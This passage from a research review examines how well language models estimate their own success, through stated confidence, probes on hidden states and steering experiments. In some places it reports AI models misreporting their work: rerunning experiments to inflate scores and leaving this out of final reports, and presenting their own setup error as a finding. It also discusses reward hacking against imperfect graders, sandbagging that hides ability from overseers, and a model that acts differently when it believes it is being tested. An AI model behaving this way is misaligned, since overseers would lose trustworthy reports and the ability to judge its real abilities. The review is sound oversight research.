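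*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about calibration training. After training, the model expressed low confidence in most of its wrong answers, but it also became less confident in its correct ones. The paper argues that the pretrained model already contained the signal, and that training improved how the model expresses it in words.

Two later papers found limits to this translation. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), stated confidences cluster on a few values even after RLCR, and right and wrong answers share those values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the problem to the narrow range of confidences that models state before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidences the model states, so a model that always says 0.9 or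 0.95 is never rewarded for saying 0.4, even when 0.4 would score higher. The paper proposes having the model attempt each question several times, deriving a target confidence from the results, and training the model on these targets first. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

Studies disagree about whether improving a model's calibration lowers its accuracy. RLCR reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on the task used in training, but *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that existing calibration methods made Qwen3-8B less accurate.

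In the RLCR reward, c is the grader's verdict, so RLCR trains a model to predict whether the grader will accept its answer. If the test suite accepts a wrong program, the model earns more reward for stating high confidence in that program.

### Agents forecasting their own success

An overseer of an agent wants to know whether a whole task will succeed, and that may depend on dozens of actions. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that usually affect several files. Another agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run the tests. The table shows the average estimates at three points during the work and after it, next to the actual success rate.

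| Model | Actual success | 25% through | 50% through | 75% through | After finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The errors leaned toward overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 0.3. Kaddour and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Barkan and colleagues (2025), which had language models predict their success on coding tasks and also found every model overconfident.

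The estimates Claude made during the work were no more informative, though they look more cautious. An accurate value estimate rises in some attempts and falls in others, but its average over all attempts stays at the overall success rate, which was about 27% here. Claude's average instead fell from 58% to 17%, and it fell slightly further in attempts that succeeded (46 points) than in attempts that failed (38 points). An overseer who stopped an attempt whenever Claude lost confidence would have been at least as likely to stop one that was going to succeed as one that was going to fail.

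Estimates made before work began separated successes from failures a little better than those made afterwards. The AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, although they point the same way for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the task's difficulty. In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it would have to guess the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a tidy patch, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

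Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates dropped by about the same amount for good patches as for bad ones, and rescaling its ordinary estimates reduced the ECE much further, to 0.01. For Claude and Gemini, the estimates dropped more for bad patches, which is what an overseer needs, but the sample was again too small to be sure.

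The reviewer in this study was a fresh copy of the model. It saw the patch or the record of the work, but had none of the hidden states of the agent that did the work. The results therefore show how well a model judges another copy's work. The agent itself might have estimated its success more accurately.

### Preferring one's own work

Favouring their own output can't be the main reason models are overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues had models judge each other's patches, and the judges were overconfident in every combination. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than those of other models, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

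When models are biased towards their own output, greater ability may not reduce the bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased and sometimes more biased.

A model's bias toward its own work does harm when the model has to choose between that work and someone else's. If the model overrates everything it writes by the same amount, its confidence still ranks its own answers correctly, and an overseer can subtract the excess.

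*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six models tested on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work met the standard the group sets for its employees. A model can miss some mistakes in such work when it evaluates itself, because it has misunderstood what happened. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

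### Flaws a model detects and flaws it describes

An overseer who sees a confidence of 0.3 can infer that something may be wrong, but not what. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model that can detect a flawed answer can also explain the flaw to a person. They trained OpenAI models to answer questions, say whether an answer contains a flaw, and write a critique of it. A single model learned all three tasks together, so in principle it could use what it learned from one task in the others.

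The researchers put detection and description on the same scale by having the model write two answers and then choosing between them in two ways. The detection score is the quality of the answer chosen by the model's yes-or-no judgment. For the description score, the model critiques each answer and a person rates how valid and severe the critiques are. The score is the quality of the answer with the less damaging critique. If choosing by judgment gives better answers than choosing by critique, the model has information about quality that its critiques don't convey.

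This gap appeared both when the model summarized passages and when it solved logic puzzles. The critiques did better than the judgments on six-digit addition and a reading-comprehension task. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest, even though larger models wrote more helpful critiques.

A model can show this gap without withholding a flaw it knows about. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognize the writing style of a person whose summaries tend to be poor and rate the answer lower without finding a specific fault. They trained the models only to imitate human examples, without reinforcement learning, so the size of the gap in 2022 is weak evidence about current models.

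A model's estimate can depend heavily on what it is asked to do. In a case from Kaddour and colleagues, a patch was supposed to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier. A reviewer asked to judge whether the patch was correct praised it and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. Another reviewer using the same model was told to look for problems. It noticed that a later step would drop the identifier from the response and gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch did fail. An overseer who asked only for a confidence estimate would have missed a flaw that the model could find and describe. The case doesn't measure the gap that Saunders and colleagues defined, because the first reviewer may never have detected the flaw.

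### Where a stated confidence comes from

A model might make up its stated confidence when asked. Kumaran and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this in Gemma 3 27B, mostly on trivia questions. Their prompt contained the question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon, after which the model gave its rating. A language model processes text in order, so its hidden state at the line break can't depend on the instructions that follow. If that state already contains the confidence, the model computed it before reading the instructions.

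The researchers replaced the model's internal representation of the answer with an average over other answers, which dropped its stated confidence to the lowest category. They then restored the original hidden state at a single token. Restoring it at the line break brought back part of the confidence, with the strongest effect around layer 25. Restoring it at the next token had no effect. Restoring it at the final colon brought back almost all of the confidence, but only in layers after 30.

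The hidden state at the line break might have carried the answer itself rather than a judgment of it. To check, the researchers copied that state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two high-confidence questions had no such effect. Steering at the line break also changed the stated confidence.

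Next, they blocked certain tokens from drawing on others, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Cutting the colon off from the question and answer changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than cutting it off from an irrelevant token. Cutting it off from the line break changed the rating in about 21% of cases. Cutting the line break off from the answer changed it in about 20%, with the effect occurring in earlier layers. The model appears to judge its answer as soon as the answer is complete, store the result at the line break, and retrieve it when asked. The effects are partial, and Kumaran and colleagues regard this as the main but not the only route to a stated confidence. They found much the same storage point in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. In Magistral, the confidence was also spread through the reasoning text, so removing it at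 the line break alone made little difference.

The stored judgment contains information beyond how probable the answer's words were. Measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while hidden states at the line break explained 38%. The extra information doesn't necessarily make the judgment better, since stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

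### Stated confidence as an output

However a model arrives at its confidence, it reports the number to an overseer as text, and training can change that text like any other. RLCR trains the model to report a more accurate number. Training on ratings from people who prefer a self-assured tone could just as easily raise the number, and the overseer would see only the number itself.

A model can also recognize a problem with its results and leave it out of its report. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe tests in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better training technique. When progress stalled, both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final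 report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. In any of these cases, an overseer who relied on the reports would have been misled.

A sandbagging model can truthfully report a low chance of success, because it can predict that it will fail on purpose. If the overseer instead asks how well it could do if it tried, the model has the same reason to hide its ability in its answer as it has to fail the task. It may still compute an honest estimate internally, as Gemma did at the line break before anyone had asked for one, but Gemma had no reason to misstate its confidence in those experiments.

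## Can a probe read the chance of success from hidden states?

A probe reads the model's hidden states instead of relying on its stated confidence. Most probes in this research predict whether an answer is correct, which is close to, but not the same as, the value of an attempt.

### Training and testing a probe

A researcher has the model attempt several thousand questions with known answers and labels each attempt 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The researcher then records the hidden state h at one layer and one token of each attempt, such as the last token of the question, and uses logistic regression to fit a linear probe that predicts the label from h. A hidden state has thousands of coordinates, so the regression usually includes a penalty on large weights to keep it from fitting noise.

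Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used an even simpler method. They averaged the hidden states for questions the model got right and for those it got wrong, then subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction. A new question's score is the position of its hidden state along that direction, measured from the midpoint between the averages. If the averages are (2, 1) and (0, 1), the direction is (2, 0), the midpoint is (1, 1), and the state (1.5, 4) scores 0.5. The score can be used to rank questions, but it isn't a probability.

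The probe then has to predict outcomes on questions it has never seen. All attempts at the same question must go in either the training data or the test data, or the probe can score well by recognizing the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that a leak of this kind inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model. A harder test applies the probe to a kind of task it was not trained on, because an overseer will rarely have labels for the task that matters.

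### Before the model writes anything

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found each model's direction using trivia questions, then applied it unchanged to other subjects. For comparison, they trained a predictor on embeddings of the question text. These embeddings come from a separate model and contain no information about the model being tested. They also asked each model for its confidence. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

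| Test questions | Probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used in training) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

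On trivia, the text predictor beat the probe for five of the six models, so the probe's score there is no evidence of self-knowledge. The transfer results are better evidence, because the text predictor lost much of its accuracy on new subjects while the probe mostly kept its own. Some models answered "I don't know" although the prompt asked for an answer. The questions that got this reply were at the low end of the direction, below those that got a wrong answer.

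The probe failed to transfer to GSM8K, where problems take several steps of reasoning. Probes trained on GSM8K did reasonably well there, so the hidden states contain information about success on these problems, but along a different direction. The directions from the smaller factual datasets were also mostly at right angles to one another. These models don't appear to have a single "success" direction that an overseer could use everywhere.

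### During the reasoning

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model's success could be predicted as it worked. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B solved problems from three mathematics collections. Each collection had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For each model and collection, the researchers trained a small neural network on the hidden states from 10,000 solutions and tested it on 1,000 more. As a baseline, they trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on the text alone. The table shows accuracy in percent before the first token and after the whole solution.

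| Model and problems | Probe, before | BERT, before | Probe, after | BERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, algebra (AQuA) | 60.0 | 53.5 | 69.4 | 50.6 |
| Llama, olympiad | 76.4 | 69.1 | 75.9 | 66.9 |
| Llama, Chinese school exams | 69.1 | 66.2 | 70.9 | 62.4 |
| Mistral, algebra (AQuA) | 64.7 | 60.1 | 80.2 | 71.8 |
| Mistral, olympiad | 71.8 | 68.8 | 75.9 | 69.6 |
| Mistral, Chinese school exams | 67.1 | 65.5 | 71.4 | 68.5 |

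Before the model generated its first token, the probe was 1.6 to 7.3 points more accurate than BERT. With 1,000 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest leads could be due to chance.

Seeing the whole solution helped surprisingly little. On the olympiad problems, the probe for Llama was no more accurate after the solution than before it. Afzal and colleagues suggest that the model has already done much of the relevant computation before it starts writing. But a probe that recognizes hard problems and ignores the solution would show the same pattern. The largest gain, for Mistral on algebra, also has a mundane explanation. These problems were multiple-choice, and Mistral often wrote that the question must contain a mistake when its result matched none of the options. BERT's accuracy also rose on these problems.

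### At intermediate answers

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then try another approach. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split such reasoning at phrases like "wait" or "alternatively". They used another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to extract the answer from each piece and compare it with the reference answer. They then trained a probe to predict whether the extracted answer was correct from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the piece. Five of the six models they studied had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output, while the sixth, QwQ-32B, had itself been trained with reinforcement learning.

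The best probe, for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, had an AUROC above 0.9. The probes were also well calibrated on the kind of problem they were trained on. The expected calibration error was 0.10 or less in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, and ranged from 0.03 to 0.13 for QwQ-32B. The next table shows how well probes for R1-Distill-Llama-8B ranked answers when Zhang and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on another. KnowLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

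| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The ranking carried over between mathematics datasets, but calibration did not. Probes trained on the two easier datasets had calibration errors of 0.25 and 0.28 on AIME, probably because about three quarters of this model's intermediate answers were right on the easier problems but only about a third were right on AIME. An overseer who used such a probe on harder tasks would probably overestimate the model's chance of success. Even the ranking transferred poorly from mathematics to logic puzzles.

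Zhang and colleagues used the probe to end the reasoning as soon as an intermediate answer scored above a threshold. R1-Distill-Llama-8B had 88.6% accuracy on MATH without early stopping. A threshold of 0.85 cut the number of tokens by 24% and lowered accuracy to 88.2%, while a threshold of 0.9 cut tokens by 19% without lowering accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a similar number of tokens.

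The probe could also predict whether an answer was correct before the model wrote it. Its accuracy was 79% at the answer, 10 points lower halfway through the piece of reasoning leading to it, and 14 points lower a tenth of the way in.

### Correctness, reward and value

The labels determine what a probe estimates. Let C be 1 when the answer is really correct, and R be 1 when the grader accepts it. A probe trained on C estimates P(C = 1 | h), while one trained on R estimates P(R = 1 | h). The difference between them is

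P(R = 1 | h) − P(C = 1 | h) = P(wrong but accepted | h) − P(right but rejected | h).

Suppose that among attempts with similar hidden states, 65% of the answers are correct. In 10% of all these attempts the grader accepts a wrong answer, and in 5% it rejects a right one. The ideal correctness probe then outputs 0.65 and the ideal reward probe 0.70. With a perfect grader, neither error occurs and the two probes agree for every hidden state. With an imperfect grader, the errors might cancel for some hidden states, but nothing guarantees that they cancel for all.

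Studies often call a probe a correctness probe when its labels are a grader's verdicts. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which studies models that write code by gradually filling in a masked text, counts a program as correct if it passes its tests. A wrong patch that passes the tests, like those in Rajan's audit, would count as correct. Even in mathematics, the label can record something other than correctness. Kirin's first GSM8K test allowed 224 tokens per answer. In a later run on 600 other GSM8K problems, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct under that limit. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the readable answers were correct. Many labels under the shorter limit therefore recorded whether the model finished within the limit.

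A correctness probe can estimate value if the grader is reliable. When the probe is trained to predict the final outcome at every step of many attempts, its best possible prediction is the average outcome given the hidden states it reads. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* that this average equals the value only if those hidden states retain everything in the text so far that helps predict the outcome.

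They tested how far real probes fall short, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics. They had the model continue from many points in each wrong solution to separate "near misses", which the model could still have rescued at every point checked, from "ruined" solutions, which a single step had made practically unrecoverable. The probe was calibrated overall and had an AUROC of 0.81. Yet for the 8-billion-parameter model, it assigned at least a 0.5 probability of being correct to 81% of the ruined solutions, compared with 47% of the near misses. Good overall calibration can hide this error because only a minority of solutions were wrong.

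The probe therefore scored the ruined solution higher than the near miss in 76% of pairs, even though the near miss has the higher value by definition at the end of the reasoning. A second probe on the same hidden states, trained partly on measured success rates, made this error in only 40% of pairs. Their training also differed in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. For an overseer, a high score on a failed attempt could mean that the model was doing its best and the probe missed a fatal step.

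### Does the probe only read how hard the question looks?

A probe can predict many failures just by recognizing hard questions. Whether that is a problem depends on when the probe reads the hidden states. Before the first token, every attempt at a question has the same hidden state, and the value is the model's success rate on that question. At that point, the overseer wants a measure of how hard the question is for this model, not for models or people in general. Once the model has started writing, the overseer wants to know how this attempt is going, which can't be determined from the question alone.

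**Features of the question.** The first control is a predictor that sees only simple properties of the prompt, such as its length, topic and keywords. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) explains how a probe can mislead without this control. If a test mixes easy questions about old events with questions about events after the model's training data ends, a "correctness" probe may only be detecting recent dates. The probe's accuracy is evidence of something internal to the model to the extent that it exceeds the simple predictor's.

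Hidden states often predict success only slightly better than simple features of the text do. Subhnil and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier using eleven features of the reasoning text, such as how often the model backtracked. "Value neurons", individual coordinates of the hidden state discussed in the next section, average 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone.

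Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, found a wider margin in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Their probe used only the hidden states from the prompt to predict whether most of five answers to a mathematics problem would be right. At low reasoning effort it had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for word frequencies and 0.62 for length. At high effort the model solved more problems, but the probe's AUROC fell to 0.64. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at high effort, so part of the information had become harder for a linear probe to read.

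**Difficulty for others.** Lugoloobi and colleagues also had ratings of problem difficulty, based on the results of students who took the same mathematics contests. Probes predicted these ratings much better than they predicted the model's own success rate, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 against 0.40 to 0.64. The hidden states therefore clearly contain information about general difficulty. But the probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted its failures better than the student ratings did, so the states also contain information specific to the model.

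One can average other models' results on each question and test whether the probe adds anything to that average. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) instead had a second model read each question and trained a probe on its hidden states to predict whether the first model would answer correctly. With three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, these outside probes did about as well as probes on the first model's own states. This could be because the models succeeded and failed on the same questions 75% to 80% of the time, so the researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

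This makes sense if a model's success on a factual question depends on whether it happened to store that fact. It also fits the small advantage Kadavath and colleagues found when models predicted their own successes. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no such advantage on a broad multiple-choice exam. After Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B were both trained to predict their own and each other's correctness, Qwen predicted Llama's results at least as well as Llama did.

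**Right and wrong attempts at the same question.** The most direct control holds the question fixed. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows why ordinary AUROC can't do this. It compares every success with every failure, including those from different questions, and so it splits into two parts:

AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions,

where λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts answer the same question.

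Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example in which an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each. It solves one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor scores every attempt with its task's success rate. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs of one success and one failure. In 18 pairs, both attempts are at the same task and have the same score, so the AUROC within tasks is 0.5. The predictor ranks 81 of the other 82 pairs correctly. Its overall AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × (81/82) = 0.90, although it can't distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task.

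λ is tiny in large datasets, and it is zero when each question has only one attempt, as in the studies by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues and by Afzal and colleagues. Bulut estimated the AUROC that problem difficulty alone can produce, using 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 at 91,573 problems. Predicting each attempt's result from the other attempts at the same problem, usually one, gave an AUROC of 0.873. Published AUROCs for probes on reasoning range from 0.79 to 0.95.

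Bulut then rebuilt one of those probes, which reads the hidden states after only four tokens of reasoning. On a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, it reached an AUROC of 0.849 across problems. When tested on separating right from wrong attempts at the same problem, using the 22 problems that had enough of both, it scored 0.496, which is chance, and it stayed at chance up to 512 tokens. A probe trained to ignore differences between problems did little better, peaking at 0.556. Most of the signal it picked up came from three problems. In two of these, the failed attempts were far shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning.

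Kirin found more on a different task, logic puzzles, using a small model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained with reinforcement learning, that runs its layers four times for each token. The probe read the first 48 tokens of each answer, before the model had stated any conclusion. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, it scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. But a simple classifier that read the same 48 tokens as text scored 75%, so the probe revealed nothing that the text didn't. The probe seems to have detected haste, because it did well mainly on pairs in which the wrong answer reached its conclusion first. Its results on GSM8K (53% of pairs ranked correctly) and on an earlier version of the model (57%) were not distinguishable from chance.

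These tests cover the early part of an attempt. Zhang and colleagues read hidden states at intermediate answers, where the model has something definite to evaluate. The same attempt can contain both right and wrong answers. Bulut predicts that the missing controls would shrink their results substantially, but hasn't tested this prediction.

### Agents that work over many steps

An early warning would be more useful for agents, whose attempts can last for dozens of actions. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), probes on small models playing a crafting game predicted failure with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.86 after just one round. In a simulated web shop, one probe's AUROC rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third. These figures pool different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain much of the probes' performance.

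Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested whether linear probes on hidden states could predict if a whole attempt at a software task would succeed. They trained the probes on hidden states after one, three, five and ten turns, using attempts by two open models that had each tried 500 real tasks ten times. The attempts came from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), which had used probes to predict the outcomes of code edits up to 25 steps ahead. Early in an attempt, the probes and the other monitors tested had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55 among attempts at the same task. For one of the two models, the test could reliably detect only an AUROC of about 0.55 or more, so it might have missed a weaker signal. In simulations, stopping attempts early was worthwhile only when a monitor's AUROC reached 0.84 to 0.93.

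In some of these experiments, predictions from an agent's visible behaviour improved after more turns. For agents running on older Llama models, the score rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty, but for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B it was still at chance after twenty. *Last Step Matters* (2026) used measures of the model's uncertainty and found a similar delay in agents doing long research tasks. Confidence at the final step was 15 percentage points higher than at earlier steps in successful attempts and 6 points lower in failed ones, but confidence before the final step did little to predict the outcome.

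An overseer can therefore use a probe at the prompt to judge which tasks a model is likely to solve, and can trust it more on familiar kinds of task. Much less evidence supports using a probe partway through an attempt to detect that the attempt is going wrong.

Researchers have also tried to improve answers using the directions that probes find. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.716 on medical questions, but steering along correctness directions left accuracy about the same or lowered it. Kirin's attempts to improve the model's answers also failed. These attempts could fail even if the models use the information, because raising an estimate of success wouldn't supply a fact the model lacks.

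## Does the model track its progress and act on the estimate?

The probes in the previous section predict how an attempt will end, but a model could contain that information and never use it. A model that used it would stay with an approach that seemed to be working, and would check its work or start over when its estimate of success fell. To find such an estimate, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched the hidden states for one direction along which activation rises when the model is on the right track, and Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for individual coordinates that predict reward.

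### A direction from a guessing game

To find their direction, Jiang and colleagues needed text in which it is clear when things start to go well, so they used a game. The player receives a paragraph and must rewrite it to meet a hidden criterion, such as containing a dash. The reply is +1 if the rewrite meets the criterion and −1 if it doesn't. After at most five attempts, the game moves on to another paragraph. The criterion never changes, so a player who works it out can succeed every time from then on.

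Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 conversations of the game in Qwen3-8B's style, using 50 criteria. In each one, the player follows wrong guesses until it discovers the criterion in a randomly chosen paragraph, from the second to the sixth. The researchers then ran these conversations through Qwen as if Qwen had written the player's turns, and recorded its hidden states.

They used the first paragraph after the discovery. Suppose the criterion is a dash, and the player writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." Before the dash, the paragraph doesn't yet meet the criterion, and after the dash it does. The researchers averaged the hidden states in each part, subtracted one average from the other, and averaged the differences over all conversations:

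v = average over conversations of (mean hidden state after − mean hidden state before).

This direction, v, is called the value axis. A new text's score on it is the cosine of the angle between v and each token's hidden state, averaged over the tokens. If v is (2, 0), a token with the hidden state (3, 4) scores 3/5, or 0.6, and one with (−3, 4) scores −0.6.

On 25 criteria not used to build it, the axis separated tokens before the key word or mark from tokens after it with an AUROC above 0.95 in layers 21 and 22. A direction that encoded position in the paragraph might also pass this test, because tokens after the key word or mark always come later in the paragraph, for new criteria as well as old ones. Value, strictly defined, also changes little at that point, since a player who has just worked out the criterion is almost certain to earn +1 even before writing the paragraph. The contrast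 may therefore reflect that the requirement is now met more than a rise in expected reward.

Jiang and colleagues also looked at which tokens the direction makes more probable. Several suggest encouragement, such as the Chinese for "go further" and "bonus points", but the two it promotes most strongly mean "other issues" and "omission". Whether the direction measures anything as general as being on the right track therefore depends on how it behaves outside the game.

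### What the axis follows outside the game

On mathematics, the axis reading matches the model's judgment of its own answers. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen answer 455 AIME questions, then asked it whether each answer was correct. The reading was higher when Qwen replied "yes" than when it replied "no". The pattern reversed when they asked whether the answer was incorrect, so the axis doesn't simply respond to agreement. They also asked 100 times per answer whether it was correct, and used the share of "yes" replies as a measure of confidence. The reading just before the reply separated confident from unconfident cases with an AUROC above 0.75. These tests compare the axis with Qwen's judgment of its answers, not with whether the answers were right.

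The reading on the axis also dropped sharply just before the model backtracked on the AIME questions. Of 4,550 attempts, 1,584 contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me recheck", and these had lower readings than the other attempts at the same distance from the start.

The coding results are harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues took correct solutions to 225 exercises from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and damaged them in four ways. They added bugs, added syntax errors, shuffled the lines, or replaced every variable name with a single letter. The correct solutions had a higher average reading than each type of damaged version. The gap was largest for shuffled lines, at 1.05 standard deviations, followed by single-letter names, at 0.69. The gaps for bugs and syntax errors were smaller. This order would be strange if the axis measured the chance of success, because a program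 still works with renamed variables, whereas a missing colon stops it from running. The axis seems to partly measure whether the code looks familiar and orderly.

Readings on real requests suggest something similar. Among some 57,000 prompts sent to Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models, the highest readings were for requests to extract figures from a passage into a fixed format. The lowest were for questions such as "is Taiwan China?", but also for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*, which is an easy task. A synopsis can be good in many ways, so the reading may depend on how precisely a request defines success. In a model trained to behave differently under evaluation, the readings were also higher for prompts it had learned to treat as tests.

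### Steering towards confidence

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behaviour by adding it to the hidden states at layer 21 for every token, including prompt tokens. They gave Qwen 400 unfinished AIME solutions and asked whether each would reach the right answer. Qwen said "yes" more often when steered up the axis and less often when steered down, and the effect again reversed when they inverted the question. When solving problems itself, Qwen backtracked less when steered up and more when steered down.

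In programming, steering up shortened the solutions and removed comments and type hints (notes on what kind of data a function expects). Steering down produced long solutions with rambling comments. In one example, the upward-steered program differed from the unsteered one only in having no type hints. Steering at several later layers changed the solutions in the same direction. The experiments didn't test random directions of the same size, so it's unclear how much of the change in style any comparable disturbance would cause.

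Larger models show a similar link between confidence and persistence. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. These models check their work far more often than they change it. They proposed an answer about eight times per attempt, but about 87% of attempts contained only one distinct answer.

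The researchers asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 9 at each proposal, then subtracted the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ones. Adding the resulting confidence direction at the end of a proposal lowered the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or similar by 0.22 to 0.34, depending on the model. Subtracting it raised the probability by 0.36 to 0.42. A stopping direction, built to separate final proposals from earlier ones, worked about as well. The two directions were almost at right angles, and the influence ran mainly from confidence to stopping. Steering along the stopping direction moved the stated confidence by about one point between the two extremes, compared with four to six points for the confidence direction. This is what one would expect if confidence is one of several things that determine whether the model stops.

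Cheng and colleagues then kept steering after a proposal in the middle of an attempt. Steering toward more confidence shortened the rest of the attempt by about 1,300 tokens on average, and steering toward less confidence lengthened it by about 2,500, with little change in accuracy. Steering from the first token shortened attempts by 8% to 20%, but one model's accuracy on AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. The researchers suggest that the model became overconfident at early steps where backtracking would have helped.

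### A direction can steer behaviour that normally doesn't depend on it

Steering shows how the model behaves when someone changes its confidence reading, but not whether the model relies on that reading when nobody interferes, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Without steering, the correlation between a proposal's position along the confidence direction and whether the model stopped there was 0.49 and 0.64 in two of their models and 0.00 in the third. In some attempts, the model also settled for an answer because it had already worked on the problem for so long.

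Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the difference directly in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*. They built on *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026), which found a steerable direction for how well things are going in models trained on mazes. In Li and Chen's experiment, Qwen3-4B moves through a maze described in text, and at some point a wind carries it onto a tile worth +15 or −15 points. In half of the runs, the model is told three steps ahead where the wind will take it. The researchers computed a direction that separates good outcomes from bad ones, then tried both adding and removing it.

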